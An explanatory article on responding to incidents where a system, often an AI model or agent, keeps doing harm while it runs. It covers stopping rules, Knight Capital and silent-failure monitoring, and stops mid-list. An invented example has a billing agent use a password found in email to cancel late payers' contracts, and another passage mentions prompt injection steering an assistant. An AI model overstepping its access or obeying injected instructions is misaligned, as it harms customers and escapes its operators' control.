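# Incident response when a system keeps running and keeps causing harm

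## How an incident differs when the system is still running

Incident response is the organised work of dealing with a technical system that has failed, come under attack or begun to do damage. An incident is any event or continuing condition in which a system causes harm, or nearly does, and someone has to respond. The most familiar kind is an outage, in which a system stops serving its users, alarms go off, and engineers work to restore it. Security teams have a similar routine for dealing with intruders.

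Some systems cause harm while they are working. People can lose money, health or legal rights for as long as an AI model keeps answering or an AI agent (a model that takes actions through other software) keeps acting. Ongoing harm is harm that accumulates while a system stays in service, and the harm rate is the amount of it per hour or day. Much of the method for responding to outages still applies, but several of its assumptions fail.

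### Ordinary incident response

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the third revision of its Special Publication 800-61. The second revision, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Incidents were relatively rare then, and responders usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the 2025 guidance replaces the cycle with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which is continuous, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Lessons feed back into all six as soon as someone learns them.

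The work of incident response has changed less than the diagram of it. In preparation, an organisation writes its procedures, decides who may disconnect or shut down which systems, and sets up monitors, which are programs that track measurements such as error rates and raise an alert when one leaves its normal range. Detection is when a monitor first raises an alert or a person first notices that something is wrong. Containment is any action that stops or reduces the harm, such as disconnecting a machine from the network or switching off a feature, whether or not anyone knows the cause. Diagnosis is the search for the cause. Remediation removes the cause and repairs the harm already done, recovery returns the system to normal service, and a post-incident review reconstructs what happened, how the response went and what should change.

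Two roles matter most. The on-call responder is the engineer whose turn it is to answer alerts, at any hour. The incident commander runs the response by assigning tasks, tracking what people have tried and making the decisions, and need not be the best technician present. Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, traces the commander's role to the Incident Command System, which firefighters established in 1968 to manage wildfires. At Google, the person who declares the incident normally commands the response until someone else takes over. An operations lead works on the system, and a communications lead keeps colleagues and the public informed. The NIST guidance is looser. It suggests that organisations consider naming a lead for each incident, and notes that senior leadership may have authority over drastic steps such as shutting down a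 critical service.

An incident at Google illustrates the routine. Early one Thursday, automated tests found that customers could not create new clusters (groups of machines that run a customer's software) on Google Kubernetes Engine. An alert reached the on-call engineer in London at 6:41 a.m. Pacific time. She saw failure rates above 60% in two zones, confirmed that customers were affected, and declared an incident at 7:06. By 9:56 her colleagues had found a plausible cause, a corrupt software image that the system needed at start-up. At 11:59 an engineer purged the image from Google's European storage, and by 12:11 p.m. the error rate in Europe was zero. The failure had lasted 6 hours and 40 minutes. The morning was confusing, but nobody doubted that something was wrong or had to argue about when it was over.

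### Five differences from an outage

The people affected by ongoing harm are often the first to notice it. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Customers and engineers, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. Part of the gap exists because the generative-AI services were immature. Of these services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Those figures may well have improved since. Another cause is harder to fix. In what Chen and colleagues call invalid inference, the model runs successfully and the service returns a bad result without any error. This was the main symptom in 14.5% of the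 high-severity incidents they studied in depth.

That is also why the monitors can look normal throughout. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, describes systems that stay available and return technically valid responses while their accuracy, fairness or safety deteriorates. Engineers call this a silent failure. It sets off no alert and is discovered by users, by auditors or by chance. An attack can also set off no alert. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), a practitioners' article from the consultancy Deloitte, gives the example of someone who manipulates a customer-service chatbot into revealing another customer's data. On the network, this looks like an ordinary request with a response code of 200, the web's standard code for success.

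Outages also get worse with time, but some end on their own. In the Microsoft data, 19.7% of the high-severity incidents cleared up without a fix, for instance because software retried a failed request until it went through. These mechanisms react to errors and missing signals. A wrong answer that arrives on time produces neither, so there is little reason to expect ongoing harm to stop before someone intervenes or people give up on the system. Nelson and colleagues define containment as preventing an incident from expanding, which suits an intruder moving from machine to machine. But a system can harm the same number of people every day without the incident expanding, and it still needs containment in the wider sense of stopping or reducing the harm.

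Recovery from ongoing harm requires both a system that no longer does the damage and some repair for those who suffered it. In the NIST guidance, recovery means returning systems to normal operations and confirming that they work normally. That was the right test for the clusters in Europe, but where normal operation caused the harm, returning to it restores the harm as well. Changing the software also leaves the people whom the system has already misled, refused or overcharged no better off.

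Lastly, keeping the service up may be the wrong goal. Nelson and colleagues describe a trade-off between a thorough investigation and a quick return to normal operations. When harm is ongoing, the system has never left normal operations, so responders must choose between investigating while it runs and stopping it first. Engineers knew of this choice before generative AI. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, another chapter from its handbooks, mostly recommends emergency measures that keep a service running, such as diverting traffic away from a broken cluster. But if a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery, Google advises that freezing the system can be better than letting it continue.

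### Three kinds of ongoing harm

The simplest case is output that gets worse without obvious signs. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers questions about doses. On a Tuesday the supplier updates the underlying model, and from then on about one answer in fifty confuses the adult dose with the child's. The answers are as fast and fluent as before, and complaints come in slowly because few customers know the right dose. If the chain still has Monday's version, a rollback (a return to an earlier version or configuration) will probably contain the harm even before anyone knows the cause.

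Other systems work exactly as their designers intended and still harm people. An insurer might train a model to pick out claims for refusal and to treat unusually long hospital stays as suspicious. Patients with rare illnesses then have their claims refused month after month. The model has no defect and no earlier version worth restoring, and the team that owns it can show that it meets its targets. The refusals may not count as an incident under the company's procedures. Nelson and colleagues use a definition from US federal law that covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority", and breaches of law or of security and acceptable-use policies. Unless the refusals break a law or one of those policies, they do not meet this definition. Someone has to decide that the refusals are harmful before any response can begin.

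An agent that acts beyond its authority raises different problems. Suppose a firm gives an agent access to its mailbox and billing system to chase unpaid invoices. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old email and uses it to start cancelling the contracts of customers who pay late. Every cancellation is a valid transaction, and the overdue balance falls, as the firm wanted. Naveed and colleagues warn that a monitor that checks only an agent's final result can miss an unsafe action that led to a correct answer. Containment here means revoking the agent's access, but that doesn't restore the cancelled contracts, which someone has to reinstate.

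A single incident can mix the three. Meghnagi and colleagues imagine a company that discovers attackers have been exploiting its AI assistant for three weeks through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text the model will read so that the model follows them. The assistant is exceeding its authority, but outsiders are directing it, and responders may at first mistake the results for poor output.

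### The timeline and its intervals

Seven moments mark the course of an incident. Onset is when the harm begins, which responders often establish only afterwards. Next come detection and the decision, when someone with the authority to act chooses to restrict or stop the system. Containment is when the harm stops or falls. The last three moments are when investigators know the cause, the repair that removes it, and the restart, when the system returns to unrestricted service.

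| Interval | From | To | What fills it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Onset | Detection | Harm that nobody has recognised |
| Decision delay | Detection | Decision | Checking reports, escalation, argument about whether to act |
| Execution delay | Decision | Containment | Carrying out the restriction or the stop |
| Exposure window | Onset | Containment | The whole period at the full harm rate |
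| Diagnosis time | Detection | Cause known | Investigation |
| Repair time | Cause known | Repair | Building and testing a fix |
| Restriction period | Containment | Restart | Running with limits, or not running |

The exposure window is the sum of the detection, decision and execution delays. Diagnosis time is not part of that sum, and it lengthens the window only if responders wait to decide until they know the cause, or cannot contain the harm without knowing it. In those cases, each extra hour of diagnosis allows more harm.

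In the cluster failure at Google, responders had no such means. Counting back from its end, the failure began at about half past five, so it went undetected for a little over an hour. The team took another three and a quarter hours after the alert to find a plausible cause, and the remedies it then pursued all depended on that finding. In its review, Google regretted the lack of what it calls generic mitigations, blunt measures that responders can apply before they understand the fault, such as undoing a recent release or steering traffic away from a troubled region.

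The moments need not come in the order of the table, and the restart is the one that most easily comes too soon. In May 2017 a Google developer happened to notice on a traffic graph that Google Home speakers were fetching voice-recognition files every half hour instead of once a day. He halted the release of the new software, which had reached 25% of users. The team blamed a bug that only partly explained the problem, raised the limit on requests and resumed the release. By 31 May, with half of users on the new version, customers were reporting errors, and the team raised the limit again, which stopped them. On Saturday 3 June the release reached every device, and over that weekend half of users' requests failed. A third increase ended the trouble on Sunday afternoon, and the team found the real cause shortly afterwards. The outage was partial and the stakes were small, but Google counts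 three occasions on which containment worked, and concludes that the team should have held back the release after the first until it knew the cause.

### What carries over to AI systems

Microsoft's security division says in a post, *Incident response for AI* (April 2026), that four principles still apply. One person must be in command, with clear authority to decide. Containment comes first, and the investigation then runs alongside it. Staff must feel safe to escalate early, because an unnecessary escalation does little harm and a late one can do a great deal. Communication should make plain what responders know, what they suspect and what they are doing. Microsoft's companion guide, *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, sets a test for containment: staff should be able to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn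 the cause.

A model's output varies, so the same prompt may produce something harmful today and something harmless tomorrow. Failing to reproduce a complaint therefore does not refute it, and one clean test does not prove that a fix worked. Microsoft recommends a period of sustained testing and monitoring after each fix. For the same reason, Meghnagi and colleagues expect investigators to reconstruct events from logs of prompts, outputs and actions instead of running the system again. Those logs may be incomplete, since privacy settings often limit what an AI service records. Microsoft also says that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees one, but it gives no case or measurement to support the figure. Severity depends more on context, because a wrong answer about medicine is worse than a wrong answer in a quiz, and some harms do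 not fit the categories that security teams drew up for data breaches. Responders may also have to read or watch distressing material for days.

Microsoft's last major point is that harmful behaviour can emerge from a combination of training data, later adjustments to the model, retrieved documents and the user's input, and an investigation may narrow the list without isolating a single defect. Responders who wait for certainty can then wait indefinitely, which is a strong reason to put containment first. However, the post goes too far when it contrasts a traditional fault in a line of code with an AI fault in a probability distribution. Chen and colleagues sorted the causes of high-severity generative-AI incidents at Microsoft, and all of them fell into ordinary categories: infrastructure (27.2%), configuration (24.5%), code bugs (21.5%), incorrect use by customers (14.1%) and operators'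 errors (12.7%). Their sample leaned towards slow and failed services and included only incidents with a detailed analysis of the cause, so it would tend to miss the cases Microsoft has in mind. The results still give responders reason to check for ordinary faults. In some of the incidents, faulty graphics processors caused a model to produce gibberish.

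## What delay costs, and when to act before the cause is known

An incident's total harm is its harm rate added up over the exposure window. If h(t) is the harm rate at time t, then

H = ∫ h(t) dt, taken from onset to containment.

Different measures shorten different parts of that window. Better monitoring detects the harm sooner. The decision is faster if the company has already settled who may stop the system, and a tested switch or rollback makes it faster to carry out. Faster diagnosis helps only if responders wait for a diagnosis before acting.

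Diagnosis is also the hardest of these to speed up. An article by the technical publisher O'Reilly, produced with Google, argues that teams can build measures against many kinds of fault far more easily than they can find causes faster. It proposes judging a team by its time to mitigate instead of its time to fix. At Microsoft, Chen and colleagues found that generative-AI incidents took 1.12 units of time to mitigate on average, against 0.65 for other services. Microsoft does not disclose how long a unit is, but at the same harm rate the slower response would let through about 70% more harm. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to reports from people. Engineers often had to pass these between teams before they reached the right one, a delay that has little to do with how hard the fault is to understand.

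### Constant, growing and irreversible harm

In the simplest case, the harm rate is constant, and total harm is the rate multiplied by the length of the window. With steady traffic, the pharmacy chatbot that confuses doses does about as much harm in its tenth hour as in its first. An hour saved in detection therefore prevents as much harm as an hour saved in carrying out the stop.

The rate of harm can also grow, for example when an agent's bad entries feed into other systems or a method of abuse spreads among users. If the rate doubles every two hours, slightly more harm occurs in the last two hours than in all the time before them. Containing the incident two hours sooner, by shortening any of the delays, therefore cuts the total harm by more than half.

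Irreversible harm needs separate treatment because remediation cannot reduce it. If a billing system overcharges customers and the company refunds them within a week, the lasting harm is much smaller than the sum taken, but a company cannot undo the publication of a medical record. The harm rate in the formula should therefore count the harm that will remain after any realistic repair, plus the cost of the repair.

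Some irreversible harm comes as a single event. Suppose a faulty agent has a 2% chance each hour of destroying records worth $5 million. The expected harm is $100,000 an hour, although most hours pass without any loss, and the chance of the event reaches about 11% over six hours. A first hour without loss is little evidence that the next will be safe. Responders can restart a system they stopped by mistake, at some cost, but they cannot recover the records. When better information is on its way, this difference is a reason to stop on weaker evidence than expected harm alone would require. Google's advice to freeze a system that may be corrupting data beyond recovery fits this case.

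### The stopping rule

Suppose responders suspect that a running system is doing harm and do not yet know why. Five quantities matter:

- p, the probability that the harm is real, which they estimate from monitoring and reports
- h, the harm rate if it is real
- c, the cost of each hour for which the system is stopped
- S, the one-off cost of stopping and restarting it
- D, the number of hours that diagnosis will still take

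If the system runs during the diagnosis, the expected harm is p × h × D. If responders stop it first and investigate while it is off, they pay c × D + S whether or not the harm is real. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

p × h × D > c × D + S,

and dividing both sides by h × D gives the rule: stop if

p > (c + S/D) / h.

The right-hand side is the threshold, the lowest probability of real harm that justifies a stop. S/D spreads the one-off cost over the hours of diagnosis, so that cost matters less when diagnosis takes longer.

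In an invented example, a company's billing agent may be overcharging customers in a way that is hard to reverse, with h = $50,000 an hour. Stopping and restarting the agent costs $20,000, plus $8,000 in lost business for each hour it is off.

| Diagnosis time (D) | Threshold for p |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.96 |
| 1 hour | 0.56 |
| 2 hours | 0.36 |
| 6 hours | 0.23 |
| 24 hours | 0.18 |

Say the team thinks there is a 40% chance that the overcharging is real. If it expects an answer within an hour, waiting costs $20,000 on average and stopping costs $28,000, so it should let the agent run. If the answer is six hours away, waiting costs $120,000 and stopping costs $68,000, so it should stop the agent. The longer the diagnosis will take, the less evidence the team needs to justify stopping, even though a puzzling fault feels like a reason to learn more before doing anything drastic. If the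 answer is less than about 29 minutes away, stopping and restarting would cost more than the harm prevented, even if the overcharging were certain. However long the diagnosis takes, the probability needed to justify stopping never falls below c/h, the hourly cost of keeping the agent stopped divided by the hourly harm, which is 0.16 here.

The rule is slightly biased against stopping. It counts S only against the early stop, which assumes that a team that waits can always repair the agent without switching it off. If real harm would eventually force a stop, the team that waits also incurs S with probability p, and the threshold becomes (cD + S)/(hD + S). In the example, this threshold is 0.40 for a one-hour diagnosis and 0.21 for a six-hour one. The correction shrinks from large to negligible as the diagnosis gets longer.

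When the harm is growing, the expected harm over the next D hours replaces h × D. If the overcharging starts at $50,000 an hour and doubles every two hours, six hours cost about $1 million instead of $300,000, and the simple threshold drops from 0.23 to 0.07.

Both versions assume that diagnosis takes as long with the system stopped as with it running. That may be false when engineers need to watch the fault happen. Preserving evidence such as logs while containing an incident, as Google advises, reduces the extra time needed to diagnose a stopped system.

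### Estimates that change during the incident

D, the estimated time to an answer, is the least reliable number in the rule. Engineers who estimate at noon that they need another hour often give the same estimate at four. If the billing team puts p at 0.5 and always expects to finish within the hour, its threshold stays at 0.56, so it can follow the rule every hour and never stop the agent. After six hours it has allowed $150,000 of expected harm, whereas stopping the agent at the start would have cost $68,000.

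Because both sides of the comparison rise in proportion to D, the comparison should use the average diagnosis time, which can be far longer than the most likely one. Suppose diagnosis has an 80% chance of taking one hour and a 20% chance of taking twelve. The average is 3.2 hours, and the threshold falls to just under 0.29. Records of how long past investigations took are probably a better guide than the current investigators' hopes. Some organisations avoid the need for an estimate with a rule that pauses the system by default after a fixed time.

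New evidence also changes p, and the simple rule leaves out the value of waiting for it. If a test due in ten minutes will almost settle the question, it may be better to wait for the result even when p is above the threshold. This is an optimal stopping problem, in which the decision-maker chooses at each step whether to act or accept further harm while waiting for one more observation. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) applies the theory to a company that may have an intruder in its network. The defender cannot see the intruder directly, only the numbers of severe alerts, lesser warnings and login attempts. At each step it can either carry on or block the public gateway, which cuts off both the intruder and the customers. The best policy is again a threshold, and the policies learned in simulation came close to it. The defender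 can block the gateway only once and the simulated attacker follows a fixed script, so the result supports the form of the rule but does not provide numbers that a responder could use.

Most responders have more than one action available. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) extends the analysis to a defender with several stopping actions, and shows that, under certain conditions, each has its own threshold. The more actions the defender has left, the less certainty it needs before using one. The billing example gives a similar result for partial measures. Suppose a filter that blocks the largest charges prevents 60% of the harm and costs $1,000 an hour, plus $2,000 to install and remove. With six hours of diagnosis ahead, the filter is worth applying once p passes about 0.04. Stopping the agent completely becomes worthwhile only at 0.50, because it prevents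 only the 40% of the harm that the filter doesn't. Without a filter, the team has a single threshold of 0.23 for stopping the agent.

### Containing first or continuing operations

Microsoft's 2026 guidance includes the principle "containment before investigation". The company's staff aim to reduce active harm within the first hour by blocking known bad inputs, filtering content or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for wider patterns and extend those measures to thousands of related items. They repair the source only after that, and Microsoft accepts that this takes longer because the first two stages have given them time.

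An earlier proposal, *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022), seems to reverse this order. It adapts information security methods to AI systems that harm people, and lists three immediate actions: continue operations if possible, find the root cause, and remedy the harm. Anyone who followed only this list would leave the system running and start investigating.

Galinkin's explanation of the list narrows the dispute considerably. In many cases, he writes, preventing another incident means removing the system from production while the rest of the response proceeds. The work that the system was doing continues without it. If a sentencing algorithm discriminates, judges go back to deciding as they did before they had it. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, the operator may suspend self-driving across the fleet or limit where the cars can use it. He suggests leaving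 the system in place only for milder harms, such as those of Twitter's image-cropping tool, which showed a "male gaze" bias and avoided non-Latin text.

Galinkin wants developers to decide before deployment what they will do instead if they have to withdraw the system. This continuity planning is a way to reduce c in the rule. A court whose judges can work without the algorithm loses little by switching it off, so a modest suspicion of harm is enough to justify doing so. A company without such a plan faces a high c and will find reasons to keep the system running. Microsoft's examples of containment are mostly filters and restrictions, which have low values of both c and S.

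Under the model, containing first is better when the harm rate is high compared with the loss from stopping, and when the cause is likely to take a long time to find. Continuing is better when the cause will soon be found, a restart is expensive, or the harm is mild. If h is smaller than c, as may well be true of the cropping tool, the threshold is above 1 and even proven harm does not justify stopping. Microsoft's principle is therefore a good default for serious harm, but a poor one to apply to every complaint about an AI system. Its remark that needless escalation does little harm is true of asking for help, but not of shutting down a service people depend on.

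Galinkin's process still differs from Microsoft's principle in that it begins only once someone has established that a harm exists, when p is already close to 1. Microsoft's principle applies while responders are still working out the scope of the problem. Galinkin offers no guidance when p is 0.3, and responders may spend most of their time at that level of uncertainty if the harm sets off no alert.

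There is some evidence that engineers can contain an incident without repairing its cause. Chen and colleagues found that code bugs caused about a fifth of high-severity incidents, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes. Engineers under time pressure preferred quicker methods such as rollback. They also faced more false alarms than colleagues elsewhere (11.0% against 3.8%). Even at the higher rate, most alarms in such services are probably worth taking seriously, although complaints about a model's answers may prove unfounded more often.

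Responders can contain a failure before they know its cause, but they need to know what kind of failure it is. O'Reilly describes a team that moves traffic away from a machine where a new release has caused errors, then sees the same errors half an hour later when the next machine receives the release.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, described what happened in its enforcement order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

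Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent these to the market until the original was filled. In the last days of July 2012, Knight's technicians installed new code on the router's servers, but one technician missed one of the eight. That server still held Power Peg, an old function Knight had not used since 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched it on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and had never retested the function. When flagged orders reached the server on 1 August, it kept sending out small orders in rapid sequence after the originals were filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

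From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. The market opened at 9:30, so staff could have used almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it did any harm.

As soon as trading opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not linked the limit to any system that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not show it. By the end of the 45 minutes, Knight held unwanted net positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. At the average pace, the trading would have passed the account's limit in about one second.

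Nearly all of the exposure window was therefore delay in deciding and acting. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and no written guidance for staff in a serious incident. Its technology team tried to find the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and further orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers as well. If the router spread orders evenly, up to eight times as many could now have triggered the defect, though the SEC gives no figure.

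The stopping rule clearly favors disconnecting Knight's router, even if a stop is assumed to be expensive. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, or roughly $610 million an hour. Suppose, for illustration, that disconnecting the router would have cost $10 million at once and another $10 million an hour. If diagnosis were expected to take half an hour, the rule would favor stopping once the probability of a fault exceeded about 5%. If it were expected to take five minutes, the threshold would be 21%. One minute of trading at the average pace would have taken the account to about seventy times its limit, which is much stronger evidence of a fault than either threshold requires.

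One weakness of this test is that the hourly rate is only an average, because Knight made the loss on the positions it had accumulated and there is no minute-by-minute record of it. The true rate may have risen as the positions grew and became harder to unwind. Another weakness is that nobody at 9:35 knew how much Knight would lose that morning. The monitoring tool lagged in heavy trading and gave inaccurate reports. Even so, the staff could see that the positions were far too large, and I doubt a better estimate of p would have changed much on its own. They needed a prepared way to stop the router and permission to use it.

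The SEC likewise concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. One of Knight's trading groups already had some strategies that shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC press release, 2013).

The reversal at Knight may have looked like the safe choice at the time, because undoing a recent change is the most common emergency measure and nobody there had realised that the old code was still present. Its failure can look like an argument for diagnosing first. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, draws a related lesson from a fifteen-minute YouTube outage in 2016, when Google's engineers tried a risky method of shedding load and caused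 a cascade of further failures. It concludes that the risk of a remedy should be in proportion to the severity of the outage. Surfing Complexity's *You can’t judge risk in hindsight* (2024) disputes that lesson, and the objection in its title applies to Knight too.

The engineers could have recognised at the time that the reversal would work only if the new code was at fault. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause. When responders act before diagnosis, they should prefer measures that don't depend on the cause, and discount the others. If a rollback has only a 60% chance of stopping the harm, its expected benefit is 0.6 × h, and the threshold for using it rises by two-thirds. Any chance of making things worse raises the threshold further. O'Reilly warns that far too many teams believe they have a safe rollback and learn during an outage that they don't.

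### Harms and costs that the rule misses

Applying the rule requires measuring harm and cost in the same unit, usually money, but some harms have no accepted price. Galinkin distinguishes harms from the unfair distribution of resources from representational harms, which reinforce the subordination of a group and are harder to quantify. People also disagree about whether deaths and wrongful imprisonment should be priced at all.

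Responders can partly avoid the problem by calculating how bad the harm would have to be to justify stopping. In the billing example, with six hours of diagnosis ahead and a 10% chance that the harm is real, stopping is right if the harm is valued at more than about $113,000 an hour. A hospital with the same stopping costs could ask whether the injuries it fears are worse than that. The answer will often be obvious, even to people who would never agree on an exact figure. This method does not account for who suffers. The total harm can look small even when one group bears all of it, and some harms may be so serious that responders should not weigh them against savings elsewhere.

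Stopping can also hurt people directly. Google compares its advice to the training of pilots, who learn to fly the aircraft before they look for the fault. A pilot cannot switch the aircraft off in the air, and some software cannot be safely switched off either. If a hospital uses a model to decide which emergency patients to see first, c includes the harm to patients who wait longer without it, along with whatever else a shutdown breaks. Those losses may exceed the harm from the model's errors, and they are easy to overlook because they begin only after the stop.

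The rule's most serious limit is that it compares total harm with total cost, while the company making the decision may count only its own share of each. Suppose that customers bear $40,000 of the hourly harm in the billing example and the company bears $10,000. With six hours of diagnosis ahead, the threshold is still 0.23 when everyone's losses count, but it rises to 1.13 when only the company's do. The company would then leave the agent running even if it were certain of the harm. Knight, by contrast, had a strong incentive to stop because the firm itself lost hundreds of millions of dollars, while its trades gave some other investors worse prices and others better ones.

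Meta's treatment of fraudulent advertising is closer to the first situation. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces a November 2025 Reuters report based on internal company documents. According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only when its automated systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or more. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher rates instead, which Meta says reduced scam reports and, slightly, its own revenue. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That amount included lost income from both fraudulent and honest advertisements. Meta says the documents give a selective view and the 0.15% was not a hard limit.

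This was a standing policy rather than a response to a single incident, but its threshold can still be used to work out how it weighed harm against cost. With no one-off cost, the rule for banning an advertiser is p > c/h, so a threshold of 95% implies that the harm from a fraudster is only about 5% greater than the cost of the ban. If income from fraud does not count as a loss, and the only cost is banning an honest business by mistake, the same threshold implies that one such mistake is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster in place. Either ratio might be defensible for some kinds of advertisement, though the people who lose their savings to the fraud would probably choose a different one.

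## Noticing harm while the service looks healthy

The stopping rule starts from p, the probability that the harm is real, but nobody estimates p until something looks wrong. That can take weeks if the system is responding normally, because most monitors check that a system responds and don't measure how its responses affect people.

### What the usual monitors measure

Engineers usually watch uptime (the share of time a service is available), latency (how long it takes to respond) and the error rate (the share of requests that fail). Chen and colleagues reproduce one of Microsoft's monitors, which opens a high-severity incident if more than 4% of calls fail over an hour. A call fails if, for example, it times out or its credentials have expired. The pharmacy chatbot that confuses doses completes every call, so this monitor would count its wrong answers as successes.

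Measures of service health are popular because software can collect them in seconds without knowing the right answer. Deciding whether an answer was harmful requires information from outside the system, such as a patient's age or what a customer did next.

According to *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that serves language models, silent failures rarely appear in issue trackers and post-incident reviews because most teams have no way to notice them. Engineers fix loud failures, such as crashes and time-outs, because monitors detect them. A team that uses its old incident reports to decide what to monitor will therefore tend to add more monitors for loud failures.

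More tests of the same kind may not help. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) follows one AI agent system in daily use, which had 4,286 tests and 827 other automatic checks. All of them passed during most of the silent failures in the study, partly because the study collected failures that the tests had missed. The more useful finding is that the failures were most often uncovered by a person looking at the product as a user would.

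### Gray failure

Engineers of large computer systems knew a version of this problem before generative AI. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes it from experience with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A system is in gray failure when at least one of its users finds it unhealthy but its observer, the component that checks for faults, reports it as healthy. Because the observer also triggers repairs, users suffer and no repair begins. A fault that both detect is soon fixed, and if only the observer detects it, the observer may be able to act before users are affected.

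In one type of incident at Azure, customers' virtual machines (computers simulated in software) lost their network connections, for instance because of a faulty driver. The program that managed these machines relied on heartbeats, regular signals that mean "still running". The heartbeats kept arriving because they travelled by an internal route that didn't use the broken network. Recovery did not start until a user reported the problem. In the case that Huang and colleagues plot, measurements inside the machine showed network traffic dropping shortly after the fault began, but the managing program had no access to them.

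Automatic recovery can make a gray failure worse. An Azure storage server was running out of capacity, but a reporting bug hid this from the manager, which kept sending it data. The server crashed, restarted, received more data and crashed again. When another check removed it from service, its load moved to the remaining servers, which began to fail in the same way.

Huang and colleagues recommend measuring several aspects of health instead of relying on a heartbeat, sending test requests that imitate real use, and pooling observations from many parts of the system. They accept that some gap will remain between what the system detects and what its users experience, since no system can measure everything.

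The concept of gray failure has to be extended for AI systems, because it covers only faults that the user notices. If a chatbot gives a parent the adult dose for a child, the parent may not notice the error, and under the 2017 definition a fault that neither the user nor the observer notices is not a failure. Finding it takes a third party who knows the right answer. Gray failures also often grow until the system stops and the observer notices, as when a program slowly uses up its memory, but a chatbot can give wrong doses indefinitely without stopping.

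### How long silent failures last

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) tries to measure how common these failures are. The dataset contains 36 incidents from public sources, including court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company reviews and press reports. Bajaj counts 19 of them (53%) as silent. This figure excludes a further 14 incidents, which are composites Bajaj constructed from anonymised company cases.

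| Class of failure | Public incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure (the machines and software that run the model) | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Integration (prompts, retrieved documents, tools) | 10 | 4 | 2 days |
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 | 3 days |
| Drift (the model's behaviour changes without the team updating it) | 4 | 2 | 5 days |
| Evaluation (the measurements themselves are wrong) | 5 | 5 | 30 days |

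The 53% is a weak estimate. Even a random sample of 36 would leave a range of roughly 37% to 68%, and this sample is far from random. Cases that reach a court are severe, and some may have become severe because nobody noticed them for so long, but failures that nobody ever discovered are missing from the sample. Bajaj also defines evaluation failures as silent, and without them the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%.

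The labels are also one person's judgement. A second engineer reviewed 20 incidents and agreed with Bajaj on the class of failure in all of them, but did not review whether the failures were silent. Bajaj introduces a lawyer's brief full of invented cases as a failure that no check caught, but then labels its detection as only delayed. The sources also include the inquiry into the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which few people would call AI.

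The order of the detection times is more believable than the percentages because it fits the design of standard monitors. These monitors catch infrastructure faults within hours, while everything else takes days or weeks to detect.

### Other signals and their weaknesses

The most direct signal is a labelled outcome, a record of what the right answer turned out to be. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical models deteriorate, describes the basic test, which is to raise an alarm when accuracy on recent cases falls a set margin below accuracy at validation. But labels often come late. A model that predicts death within 14 days can't be scored for two weeks. Some labels never come. An insurer that refuses a valid claim learns of its mistake only if the patient appeals. The choice of score matters too. Guan and colleagues cite a study of models for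 acute kidney injury that kept ranking patients correctly for nine years while their stated probabilities drifted away from the real rates, which a hospital checking only the ranking would have missed.

Without labels, a team can compare the model's recent outputs with earlier ones, for example by length, stated confidence or share of refusals. A shift may be harmless, such as when a clinic starts to see younger patients. A worse error is to miss harm that causes no shift, as when new medical guidelines change the right treatment and the model keeps recommending the old one, or when the system has been harmful since launch.

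Disagreement between models is a more selective signal. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present a method called D3M, which aims to ignore changes that do no damage. It has three steps:

1. In training, the last layer of the model learns a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. Sampling from that range gives many slightly different versions of the model.
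2. In calibration, the monitor takes repeated batches of familiar data and measures how often each sampled version disagrees with the main model. It records the highest disagreement rate in each batch.
3. In deployment, it does the same with new, unlabelled data, and raises an alarm if the highest rate exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded ones.

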